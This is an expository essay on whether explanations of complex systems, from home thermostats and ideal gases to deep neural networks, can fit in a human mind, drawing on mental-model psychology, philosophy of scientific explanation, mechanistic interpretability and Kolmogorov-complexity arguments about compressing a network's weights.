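# Which Explanations of Complex Systems Can Fit in a Human Mind, and How to Tell Before Starting

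## What a mental-model explanation is

A mental model is a simplified picture of a system that a person can hold in mind and run forward to predict what the system will do. Nearly everyone has a mental model of a household thermostat, though many people's models are wrong. A mental-model explanation gives its reader such a picture. Many true and useful accounts of a system do not. A complete record of a machine's workings may run to billions of numbers, too many to hold in mind, and a forecasting program may be right every time without its user knowing why.

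Deep neural networks, the programs behind current language models, have made the distinction matter in practice. Engineers can read every number inside such a network but usually cannot predict how it will respond to a new input. Explaining even one small behaviour can take months, so researchers would like to know early which systems, and which of their behaviours, have explanations that fit in a human mind. Biologists ask the same question about cells, and economists ask it about markets.

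### Models that run in the head

The idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) described prediction by thought as three steps: a person translates outside events into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to new symbols, and translates the result back into events, as when an engineer builds a bridge from a design. Some machines do the same. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, adds up oscillations of different frequencies to trace the height of the tide. It shares with the tide what Craik called "relation-structure", meaning that it works the way the tide works in the respects that matter at the moment, even though it looks nothing like the sea. Craik thought that brains model the world because this lets people try out alternatives without carrying them out. An engineer can compare designs in thought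 without building each bridge and sending a train over it. He also held that every model breaks down somewhere, because it differs from the process it imitates.

Philip Johnson-Laird turned this into a theory of reasoning in his 1983 book *Mental Models*. An online introduction to the theory, *What are mental models?*, compares a model to a stick figure, which keeps the structure of a body and leaves out the fingers. Each model stands for one possibility, and a conclusion is valid if it holds in every model that fits the premises. According to *Reasoning about possibilities*, Johnson-Laird wanted the parts of a model to correspond to the parts of the situation, while Craik wanted only the same inputs and outputs. This slightly understates Craik's view, since his tide machine combines oscillations much as the tide does. But the contrast is real, because two mechanisms can produce the same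 outputs in different ways.

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, watched people use everyday devices. His 1983 observations, as restated in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023), were that people's mental models are often incomplete and unstable, mix up different parts of a system, and favour simple rules. People build these models through use and keep them for as long as they work.

Home heating is the standard example. The anthropologist Willett Kempton interviewed Michigan residents about their thermostats and inferred two theories from their answers. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it near the setting, while the furnace burns at a constant rate. In the valve theory, the dial works like a gas pedal, and a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton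 (1986) estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held at least part of the valve theory. His evidence was thin and came from twelve of his own informants, residents of 38 houses in Wales, and 43 college students.

A homeowner who holds the feedback theory comes home to a house at 55 °F and wants it at 68. She can predict that the furnace will run until the room reaches 68 and then click on and off. She can answer a "what if" question, such as whether setting the dial to 85 would bring the air to 68 any sooner (it would not). She can also choose an intervention, such as clearing a blocked vent when one bedroom stays cold. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) adds that someone with a good mental model knows the system's limits. A wrong model leads to wrong interventions, sometimes with serious consequences. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, gives the case of the Three Mile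 Island reactor, where the coolant was dangerously low and turning to steam, which raised the pressure. Operators saw the high pressure, concluded that there was too much coolant and pumped large amounts off.

It is harder to show that people actually reason with these theories and don't just talk that way. Gentner cites as evidence the match between Kempton's two theories and records of real thermostats, but Kempton's own paper provides weaker support. He picked two households from 26 New Jersey townhouses with hourly thermostat records. In one, the setting changed around bedtime and meals, and in the other, somebody turned the dial almost every waking hour. He interviewed neither household, and he allows that a quarrel over the temperature could leave the same record. Electricity provides a better test. Gentner reports that people who pictured current as water flowing through pipes made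 more accurate predictions about combinations of batteries, while people who pictured a crowd passing through gates did better on combinations of resistors. We would expect this result if both groups were working out their answers from the picture.

A wrong model can also serve its owner well. Valve theorists correctly expect higher settings to burn more fuel. They turn the dial up high on entering a cold house, and Kempton argues that this does make them comfortable sooner, since a person who is chilled through, among cold walls, still feels cold when the air has reached its normal temperature. One of his informants had a husband who followed the feedback theory to a false conclusion: that turning the heat down to 55 at night saves nothing, because everything in the house must be warmed up again. A little algebra shows what he was missing. Let $T$ be the indoor and $T_o$ the outdoor temperature,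 let the furnace warm the house at a rate $h$ when it is on ($u=1$) and not at all when it is off ($u=0$), and let heat leak out in proportion to the gap:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = h\,u - k\,(T - T_o)$$

Over a day that begins and ends at the same indoor temperature, the left side adds up to zero. This gives $h\int u\,dt = k\int (T - T_o)\,dt$, so burner time is proportional to the average gap between indoor and outdoor temperatures. Letting the house cool at night narrows the gap and saves fuel. Reheating it in the morning only makes up for heat that the furnace did not have to supply while the house was cooling. The husband's theory of the thermostat was fine, but he had no theory of heat loss to go with it.

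### Traces, proofs, stories and forecasts

Several other things pass for explanations but do not give the reader a model to run. One is a complete and accurate causal trace of the heating system for one January, which records every sensor reading, every closing of the switch, and every second of flame. If the dial never stood at 60 that month, the owner cannot find in the trace what a steady setting of 60 would have cost. She would first have to extract a rule from it, and that rule would be her explanation.

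A formal proof guarantees that a statement is true. Suppose the thermostat's switch closes one degree below the setting and opens one degree above it, the outdoors is colder than this band, and the furnace can heat the room faster than the room loses heat. Then a temperature inside the band stays there, because at the lower edge the furnace is on and the room warms, and at the upper edge it is off and the room cools. This proof also lets the reader picture how the system behaves. A computer could certify the same claim for a digital thermostat by checking millions of internal states one after another. The guarantee would be just as good, but it wouldn't give the reader a model to run mentally.

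People easily come up with explanations after the fact. Norman (1988), in *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things*, remarked that the slightest clue sets the mind "providing explanation, rationalization, understanding". Kempton's most articulate valve theorist, whom he calls Bill, remembered that his parents' furnace used to go on and off by itself at night, which no valve does. He correctly supposed on the spot that some sophisticated thermostats regulate themselves. But seven months later Bill told Kempton that he had soon forgotten the idea and had probably gone back to using his thermostat as before. Since even a true explanation may not guide a person's predictions, and a false one can sound just as good, the test is what the person expects before the event.

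The remaining case is the black-box predictor. A program fitted to two years of hourly records might forecast tomorrow's gas use better than any engineer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare such predictions to an oracle's, because the only reasons to believe them lie outside their content, chiefly in the predictor's track record. If the owner replaces her furnace with a heat pump, the track record no longer applies, and she can't work out which forecasts will now be wrong. Philosophers disagree about which of these things count as explanations, but a mental model has to meet the narrower requirement that the reader can run it in their head.

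### How much a head can hold

The bottleneck is working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* estimated that people can hold about seven items. Nelson Cowan's 2001 review, *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, lowered the estimate to about four in experiments that kept people from rehearsing or grouping the items. Both counted in chunks. A chunk is a group of elements that long-term memory already ties together, so the group takes up only one place in working memory. The letters F, B and I are one chunk for someone who knows of the agency and three for someone who doesn't.

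The feedback theory of the thermostat just about fits in mind, with four parts: a setting, a room temperature, a switch and a furnace. Adding heat loss through the walls and the slow warming of the furniture makes six. Johnson-Laird's theory implies a similar limit, since reasoning gets slower and less reliable as the number of alternative models grows. According to a blog post, *science of mental models* (2024), he puts the upper limit at three models at once, and people do better when they can write the possibilities down.

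Experts get around the limit by using bigger chunks. Miller described an experimenter who taught himself to recode binary digits in groups of five and could then repeat forty of them. In a 1973 study, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players chess positions for five seconds. The master rebuilt much more of a position from a real game than the beginner did, but lost almost all of this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. So chunking depends on regularities that the system has and that the expert has spent years learning. A heating engineer holds "feedback loop" as one item and has room left to think about the walls. Familiarity also saves effort in another way. Gentner notes that people who know a system well often stop simulating it and recall the outcome instead.

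Even so, experts run only pieces of a large system in their heads. *Modeling complexity*, a study of systems biologists who build computer models of biological networks, found that they mentally simulate limited aspects of a network's dynamics, for example to find errors, and leave the rest to the computer. Cowan's figure is only a rough guide here, because it comes from experiments with simple items such as letters and digits, while the parts of a mental model interact as it runs.

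### Inside a deep network

An artificial neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function:

$$a = \phi(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's activation. A simple example is a neuron that works as a crude thermostat. If the dial setting has a weight of +1, the room temperature has a weight of −1, and $\phi$ returns 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise, then the activation is 1 exactly when the furnace should burn. The neurons in a network are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as input. A deep network has many layers.

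Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how training, rather than a person, sets the weights of a large network. Researchers start a language model with billions or even trillions of random parameters (the weights and constants such as $b$) and have it predict the next word in a snippet of text. A separate algorithm then nudges the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. In symbols, each step replaces the parameters $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a list of numbers for each token, and alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens' lists, and feed-forward layers,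 which work on each list separately.

Interpretability researchers try to explain trained networks, and those in the mechanistic branch do so by looking inside them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the language a text is in. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the activations to see whether they carry information about some property. Ablation means switching a component off and watching what changes, like cutting the wire to the thermostat's sensor. In activation patching, the researcher records activations on one input and inserts them while the network processes another. If inserting a warm house's temperature reading into a cold house's thermostat keeps the furnace off, the switch depends on that reading. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out one task. A sparse autoencoder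 is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set.

### Known at the bottom and still not understood

In 1982, the vision researcher David Marr proposed that a machine that processes information needs to be described at three levels. The computational level covers what the machine is for and why its strategy suits that goal. A thermostat, for example, is for keeping a room near a chosen temperature. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and the representations it works on. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with the setting, then switches the heating on or off. The implementation level covers the physical parts, such as a bending strip of metal or a chip. Valve theorists are roughly right about the thermostat's purpose but wrong about its algorithm.

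For a neural network, the implementation level consists of matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that researchers know essentially everything about it formally. Researchers understand each part but not the system. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about training: every weight, activation and gradient can be recorded, so the obstacle is complexity, not opacity. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a workshop proposal, calls generative AI systems "opaque by design", but it is concerned with users, who see none of those numbers. A researcher sees all of them and is in the same position as the owner with the January trace. Simon and colleagues compare a theory that described everything to a map as big as the world, which would be little help.

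The researcher wants an account at the algorithmic level that is also faithful, meaning that it matches what happens inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish this explanatory faithfulness from behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness requires that the intermediate values in the explanation closely match the network's activations, layer by layer, over some distribution of inputs. An explanation that reproduced every activation would leave nothing out, which conflicts with brevity, so explanatory faithfulness has to be a matter of degree. They think the whole enterprise rests on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise.

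### Six questions inside "feasible"

Whether the conjecture holds for a given network breaks down into at least six questions, and a system can do well on some and badly on others. The answers also depend on the explanation's scope (the inputs and behaviours it claims to cover) and its precision (how closely it must match the system within that scope).

- Does a short explanation exist? This is a matter of compressibility, or how much shorter a description can be than the thing it describes at a given precision. Two sentences cover a thermostat to within a degree or so. They do not cover the temperature in every corner of every room.
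- Can anyone predict the behaviour by a shortcut? The heat balance above gives a day's burner time without stepping through each switching of the furnace. A process is computationally irreducible if no such shortcut exists and the only way to get the outcome is to run it.
- Does the system have separable parts? An engineer can study the furnace and the thermostat one at a time because little more than a wire connects them. In a nearly decomposable system the parts interact strongly inside themselves and weakly with one another.
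- Is the explanation unique? The valve theory predicts higher fuel bills at higher settings, and so does the feedback theory once heat loss is added to it. The bills then cannot decide between the two, whereas the sound of a furnace shutting itself off at night can. Identifiability means that the evidence singles out one explanation.
- What does it cost to find? A screwdriver and ten minutes will do for a thermostat. A network might have a short explanation that no laboratory can afford to search for.
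- Can people grasp it? A zip file is shorter than the original, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that it brings anyone more understanding. The usual yardstick is simulatability, the degree to which a person given the explanation can predict the system's outputs. The bar may be low: Kempton suspected that the feedback theory, once it included heat loss, was already more than most people would bother to learn about their heating.

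## The kinds of explanation science offers and what each requires

Whether a system has an explanation that fits in a human mind depends partly on what sort of explanation would satisfy the person asking. Philosophers of science have described at least seven sorts, and each is available only for systems with certain properties. A gas is a good test case because some of the seven suit it very well and others don't apply. A litre of air at room temperature contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules. Nobody can track them all, but a schoolchild can learn in an afternoon how the air will respond to heating or squeezing.

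### Derivation from laws

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to derive it. The premises must be true, and they must include at least one law of nature without which the derivation would fail. For a thin gas the law is

$$PV = nRT$$

where $P$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume, $n$ the amount of gas, $T$ the temperature above absolute zero and $R$ a constant. If a sealed can of air warms from 20 °C to 80 °C, $T$ goes from 293 to 353 kelvin, so the pressure must rise by about 20%. Hempel thought that such a derivation brings understanding because anyone who had it would have expected the event. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts, he also accepted explanations from statistical laws, provided that they make the event likely. A high rate of recovery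 under penicillin can explain why one patient got better. If the rate were below one half, a patient who took the drug and recovered would have no explanation of this kind.

The system has to follow regularities that are more than accidents. Hempel's example of an accident was a school board whose members all happened to be bald in 1964. Heating a gas explains why it expands, but joining the board doesn't explain why anyone is bald. Hempel never found a satisfactory way to tell laws from accidents. The problem is worse in biology and economics, where useful generalisations have exceptions or hold only in a narrow domain.

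Deep learning has some regularities of this kind, mostly about training. One concerns the step size $\eta$, also called the learning rate. Along a direction in which the error curves like $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$, a step of gradient descent changes $x$ to

$$x - \eta\lambda x = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x$$

If the curvature $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which the largest curvature climbed during training and then hovered near $2/\eta$, which is 200 for a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01. The derivation accounts for the value $2/\eta$, but explaining why training settles there instead of diverging requires a further argument about the shape of the error surface. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of the climb in realistic networks.

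Scaling laws describe how a network's average error on new data falls as a power of its size, roughly $L \propto N^{-\alpha}$ for $N$ parameters. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and computation. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, ten times as many parameters would cut the error by about a fifth. Researchers can measure these exponents but cannot yet derive them for realistic settings, so the laws resemble Boyle's law before anyone had a molecular theory of gases. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, objects that predictions in deep learning mostly hold only in closely related settings, whereas the gravity that pulls a stone down also holds the Moon in its orbit. This is a fair criticism of deep learning as a science, but it matters less for a mental model. Boyle's law also fails in some conditions, such as when steam is about to condense, but people use it safely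 because they know roughly what those conditions are. A more serious limitation is that scaling laws predict only averages, so someone who knows a language model's average error to three decimal places still can't tell how it will answer a particular question.

### Causes that someone can change

A valid derivation doesn't always explain its conclusion. The height of a flagpole can be derived from the length of its shadow and the height of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the pole's height. In *Making Things Happen*, James Woodward (2003) identifies the direction of explanation by considering what would happen under an intervention. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but tilting the ground to lengthen the shadow doesn't change the pole. On his account, one variable causes a second if the second would change under an intervention that affects it only by changing the first.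 Someone who has the explanation can then work out what would have happened if things had been different. In the sealed can, warming the air raises the pressure, but bending the needle of the pressure gauge changes only the reading, even though the reading had matched the pressure exactly until then.

A causal explanation requires that someone could, at least in principle, change one variable and leave the rest alone, and that the relation being explained would survive the change over some range. Neural networks meet the first condition better than almost anything else in science, because a researcher can set any activation to any value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on this in their test for whether a pattern of activations represents a property, which they adapt from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A probe must be able to read the property from the pattern, removing that information must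 make the network worse at its task, and patching in the pattern from an input that has the property must make the network process another input as if it had the property too. The probe alone is not enough. If it detects that a text is in French, but deleting this information changes nothing downstream, the pattern is correlated with the language but the network does not use it. The second condition is harder to meet, because setting an activation by hand may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, where its parts respond differently.

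### Mechanisms

A person can know that something is a cause without knowing how it works, as when a randomised trial shows that a drug brings recovery but not how it acts in the body. Describing the mechanism fills this gap. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) draws on biology to describe a mechanism as a set of entities and activities, organised so that together they regularly bring about some change. In a nerve impulse, for example, channels in the cell's membrane open and close in a fixed order and let charged atoms through.

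The mechanism behind the gas law is collisions. Take a molecule of mass $m$ in a cubic box of side $L$, moving towards one wall at speed $v_x$. It hits that wall every $2L/v_x$ seconds and transfers momentum $2mv_x$ each time, which makes an average force of $mv_x^2/L$. Adding up $N$ molecules that move equally in all directions, and dividing by the area of the wall, gives

$$PV = \tfrac{1}{3}Nm\langle v^2\rangle$$

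where $\langle v^2\rangle$ is the average squared speed. Comparing this with the gas law shows that temperature is proportional to the molecules' average energy of motion. Someone who pictures this can see that in a hot can the molecules hit the walls harder and more often, and that in a smaller can they have less far to travel between hits. The picture also gives a warning that is missing from the law. If the molecules are so crowded that their own size takes up much of the box, the calculation no longer holds.

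A mechanism needs lasting parts that do different jobs in a stable arrangement. Some causal systems may lack such parts, like the complex processes without fixed, machine-like parts that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) mentions. Even when a system has parts, people can study them one at a time only if the system is nearly decomposable.

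Induction heads in language models are a simple example. A head is one of several units that run in parallel in an attention layer. One head records, at each token, which token came before it. A later head uses these records to find earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed them. If a text has mentioned "Dr Okafor" once, the two heads make "Okafor" more likely after the next "Dr". A reader who knows this can predict that the model will repeat even an invented name, and that disabling the earlier head will weaken the copying.

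Researchers looking for a mechanism also need to study how the system behaves. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers make too little use of purely behavioural evidence, such as edge cases and patterns of breakdown. Such evidence can suggest what algorithm to look for.

### How much detail to leave out

In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the nerve impulse that gave the membrane's channels a role without specifying the molecules that open and close them. Craver calls the model a mechanism sketch and thinks that filling in the relevant detail would improve it as an explanation. If he is right, the best explanation of a large network is also the least likely to fit in a human mind, because it contains the most relevant detail.

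Michael Strevens starts from the same full causal story and removes everything that made no difference to whether the event occurred. When a rock breaks a window, its exact path and the shapes of the splinters are left out. He also requires the remaining causes to be physically alike, so "a rock or a sonic boom" is not one explanation of a broken window, even though either can break one. This requirement could make networks hard to explain, because if a network reaches the same answer by several unrelated routes, removing detail will leave a list of cases instead of a simple story.

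In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice defended models that share hardly any details with their targets. One of their examples is a computer model in which particles move around a grid and collide according to a few simple rules, yet on a large scale flow like a real fluid. They argue that the explanation lies in a separate demonstration that a whole class of systems, including water and the grid model, behaves alike on a large scale whatever the small-scale details. Marc Lange replied in 2015 that this account may turn out to be no different from the ordinary view, in which a model explains through the features it shares with its target. On either view, most of the small-scale details must make no difference to the behaviour being explained. In a thin gas, for example, molecules have a size and attract one another, but treating them as points that don't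 interact barely changes the calculated pressure.

Something similar may hold for very wide networks. According to Simon and colleagues, as the number of neurons in each layer grows towards infinity, theorists can often describe the neurons as a population instead of tracking each one. Many theorists suspect that real networks are noisy approximations to these infinite ones, though nobody has proved it. Some evidence suggests that architectural details also make little difference to what trained networks produce. Image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

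A simplification can remove the thing that needs explaining. The infinite-width limit of a neural network depends on how fast the initial weights shrink as the layers get wider. In the "lazy" version, the mathematics is easy, but the network's internal representations hardly change during training. Real networks do learn new features, so the lazy limit explains little about where those features come from. Features do change in the "rich" version, but the mathematics is harder.

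### Purposes and beliefs

A functional explanation says what a part contributes to a system. It only makes sense if some process (design, natural selection or training) favoured the part because of that contribution, so it suits a heart, which pumps blood, but not a gas. Training meets the condition because it adjusts a network's weights to reduce error. Many image networks develop units that respond to edges, much like cells in the visual cortex, and one functional explanation is that both systems recode their input to remove redundancy. If so, a new network trained on ordinary photographs should also develop edge detectors. Training also leaves by-products, so a component can be present without helping, and a researcher has to remove it to find out whether it helps.

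In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett described a way to predict a system's behavior without knowing anything about its parts. The observer assumes that the system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett applied this even to a thermostat, which "wants" the room at 68 degrees and "believes" that it is colder, although a simpler explanation works just as well there. The method is more useful for a chess program. Nobody can follow the millions of positions the program examines, but any player can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

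People also treat language models as agents with beliefs and goals when they expect a chatbot to know the capital of Peru and to try to help. Simon and colleagues call the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals its psychology, and distinguish it from the physics of training and the biology of internal mechanisms. Treating a model as an agent works as long as it behaves roughly as a rational agent would, but people can't tell from this approach when the model will stop doing so. Nguyen points to models that could solve research-level mathematics problems yet answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Someone who predicted their answers by imagining a good mathematician would have expected them to get this comparison right.

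### Where the network came from

A gas in equilibrium keeps almost no trace of its past. Two identical cans of gas at the same temperature and pressure behave alike, even if one was in a freezer last week. A trained network's weights, however, are the product of a long history, which suggests explaining the network by how it came about.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a programmer can define an object-recognition network in fewer than 100 lines of code, and training then produces millions of weights. Students learn to understand the code, but nobody can say how the weights tell a cat from a dog. They therefore propose understanding a network through its objective, architecture and learning rule.

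Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on how far a trained network can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows a similarly compact set of rules for Go, and a player who knows any small set can still improve a great deal by learning more. Recognising objects is more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, which they could not have derived from any principle. A network that performs as well as people do has to store such facts, so Lillicrap and Kording expect that no short description of it could perform the same task. They think the same is true of brains. They reject the comparison with a gas, whose atoms are interchangeable, because each brain cell may be unique, with effects of experience that go back to birth.

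This is a good argument against a short description that would replace the network, but a weaker one against a short description of how the network uses what it has stored. A librarian can explain the catalogue in five minutes without reciting the books. Lillicrap and Kording leave room for such a description when they say that someone may one day find a useful intermediate language for trained networks. In 2019 they judged that existing methods gave no good understanding of AlexNet (an image classifier) or GPT-2 (a language model), but this was an informed opinion that they did not test on anyone.

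Someone who knows only a network's recipe can predict mostly the effects of changing it. For example, if the training pictures include no zebras, the network won't learn the word for them. Neuroscientists use the same approach to ask why brain cells respond as they do. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), the network's architecture stands for what is built into the brain, the training data for experience, the objective for the reason a region responds as it does, and the learning rule for how the brain adjusts. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) compares this approach to evolutionary explanation, which links an animal's functions to its environment, but cautions that the link from these ingredients to the trained network is "typically not rigorous".

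Simon and colleagues want to make it rigorous. They predict a "learning mechanics" that would derive the coarse statistics of training from first principles, and their simplest example is a network without the nonlinear functions, so that its layers just multiply matrices. In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, from suitable starting weights and with suitably prepared data, such a network learns each pattern in the data independently. With two layers of weights, the learned strength $a$ of a pattern follows

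$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

where $s$ is the pattern's strength in the data and $\tau$ sets the pace. Growth is slow at first, then fast, and stops when $a$ reaches $s$. A pattern that is twice as strong takes about half as long to learn. A person can easily remember that strong patterns come first, each after a long wait. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complicated ones, though no general theory of this kind covers them yet.

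The theory also has practical uses. If engineers scale a network's weights and learning rates with its width in the right way, the best learning rate stays about the same as the network gets wider, so they can tune a narrow one and reuse the setting. Simon and colleagues cite such results against sceptics who doubt that theories of toy systems will ever extend to language models. They concede that building up to language models will take a long time, and that a theory of training will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. Learning mechanics therefore has a different aim from explaining one trained network. It might help an engineer predict how training will go without explaining why a chatbot gave a strange answer.

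### What counts as mechanistic interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers only the network, which in a language model turns a text into probabilities for the next token. This excludes system-level explanations, which also cover the surrounding software, such as prompts and tools. An explanation based on the reasoning a chatbot writes out before its answer is system-level.

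An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with an epistemic explanation, which may use convenient fictions to make behaviour easier to predict. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. This rules out explanations that only cite a factor that changes the odds, such as explaining ice cream sales by their correlation with temperature. It also rules out explanations by purpose, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call telic, and by general laws, which they call nomological. A falsifiable explanation is one an experiment could show to be wrong.

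Of the seven kinds, only mechanisms clearly qualify. Interventions supply evidence for a mechanism, but a single cause and its effect would leave gaps in the causal chain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not dismiss the kinds of explanation they exclude, and they describe the focus on models as a historical accident. That focus is limiting because a system of many interacting agents may behave in ways that no single network explains, just as no single bird explains what a flock does. The ban on gaps also creates a difficulty. In a large network, a chain without gaps will usually be long, so a version that a person can run in their head will have to skip or merge steps. Philosophers have argued at length about whether such a simplified version can still give real understanding, often using gases as their example.

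### Understanding with false models

An explanation can exist without anyone understanding it. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, Henk de Regt (2017) ties understanding to skill. He argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. One sign of intelligibility is that they can see the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, they can see that heating a can of gas raises the pressure by picturing the molecules hitting the walls harder. Someone could check every line of a derivation from the gas law and still be unable to do this. De Regt's test is therefore close to a test of whether the theory gives its user a mental model.

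The picture is false, since real molecules have size and interact with each other. Catherine Elgin's *True Enough* (2017) calls such idealisations felicitous falsehoods. The ideal gas does not exist, but it displays a feature that real gases share and that their other properties obscure. Angela Potochnik's *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) argues that science aims at understanding rather than truth, and that people, whose minds are limited, need idealisations to pick out causal patterns in a complicated world. Strevens keeps understanding tied to truth by arguing that treating molecules as points expresses the true claim that their size makes no difference to the pressure of a thin gas.

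Strevens's view also suggests that an idealisation is good, rather than a mistake, if what it gets wrong makes no difference to the behaviour being explained. The valve theory of the thermostat is a mistake because it is false about how the furnace responds to the dial, which is what people use it to predict. A simplified circuit for a language model can omit many weak connections, but someone has to check that they make no difference to the behaviour the circuit is supposed to explain.

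Emily Sullivan (2022) argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that when scientists use a neural network to understand the world, its opacity matters less than "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. A network that recognises skin cancer can add to doctors' understanding because much independent research links the look of a lesion to the disease. A network that supposedly detects sexual orientation from faces has no such support. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied, in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, that ignorance about networks does limit what scientists can understand with them. Even if Sullivan is right, her argument concerns understanding skin cancer, not the network. A dermatologist could learn a lot about moles from the classifier without being able to predict how a ruler in the photograph would affect its output.

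The seven kinds of explanation support quite different predictions about a network:

| Kind | What the system must be like | Example in deep networks | What its holder can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation from laws | It follows regularities that are more than accidents | Scaling laws; curvature that levels off near $2/\eta$ | The average error of a larger network, but not its answer to one question |
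| Causal intervention | Someone can change one variable alone, and its effect is stable | Ablation and activation patching | How the output will shift if that activation changes |
| Mechanism | It has lasting parts with different jobs in a stable arrangement | Induction heads | Which text the model will copy, and what will fail if a part is missing |
| Minimal model | Most details make no difference to its large-scale behaviour | Infinitely wide networks | Whether internal features will change during training |
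| Function | Some process favoured its parts for what they contribute | Edge detectors in image networks | Which features a new network will develop on similar data |
| Intentional stance | It behaves roughly as a rational agent would | Treating a chatbot as a knowledgeable helper | Its response to ordinary requests, but not its odd failures |
| Origin | A short recipe produced it, with effects that people can trace | Objective, architecture and learning rule; Saxe's linear networks | What a change of data or recipe will do, and which patterns the network will learn first |

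## Is there a short enough explanation?

Any kind of explanation has to be short for a person to run it in their head. The weights of a leading language model fill terabytes and a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte, so it is very unlikely that a paragraph could reproduce the weights. But hardly anyone wants a paragraph that reproduces them, so the difference in size doesn't show that no usable explanation exists, as critics of interpretability sometimes argue.

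### Counting short descriptions

The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, since the only way to specify it is to list the tosses. For a function $g$, such as the one that takes a network's inputs to its outputs, Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, writes

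$$K(g) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p,x) = g(x) \text{ for every input } x\,\}$$

where $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer, $p$ is a program and $|p|$ is its length. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, which is roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

A paragraph of one kilobyte contains about 8,000 bits. There are $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{8000}$, or just under $2^{8001}$, different descriptions of at most that length. A one-terabyte weight file contains about 8 trillion bits, so there are $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible files. Since each description reproduces at most one file, fewer than one file in $2^{7{,}999{,}999{,}991{,}999}$ has a paragraph that reproduces it. Even small savings are rare, since by the same count fewer than one file in $2^{99}$ has a description at least 100 bits shorter than itself.

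This is true of files in general, but a particular file may be an exception. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, which means no program can work it out for every file. A researcher who finds a short program for a file has shown that the file is simple, but failing to find one shows very little, because a short program may still exist. So researchers can't determine whether the network has a short explanation by measuring its complexity before they start.

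### The argument from size

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a less formal version of the argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). It has roughly four premises:

- A model's abilities are in its weights, which run to terabytes.
- A usable explanation should ideally fit in a person's short-term memory, so it can't be much longer than a paragraph.
- If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably make the model itself far smaller, and nobody would have needed such a complex system.
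- A summary that leaves out detail loses the edge cases, which are often where the risks are.

They conclude that it may not be possible to explain such a model succinctly. They also quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved "ages ago".

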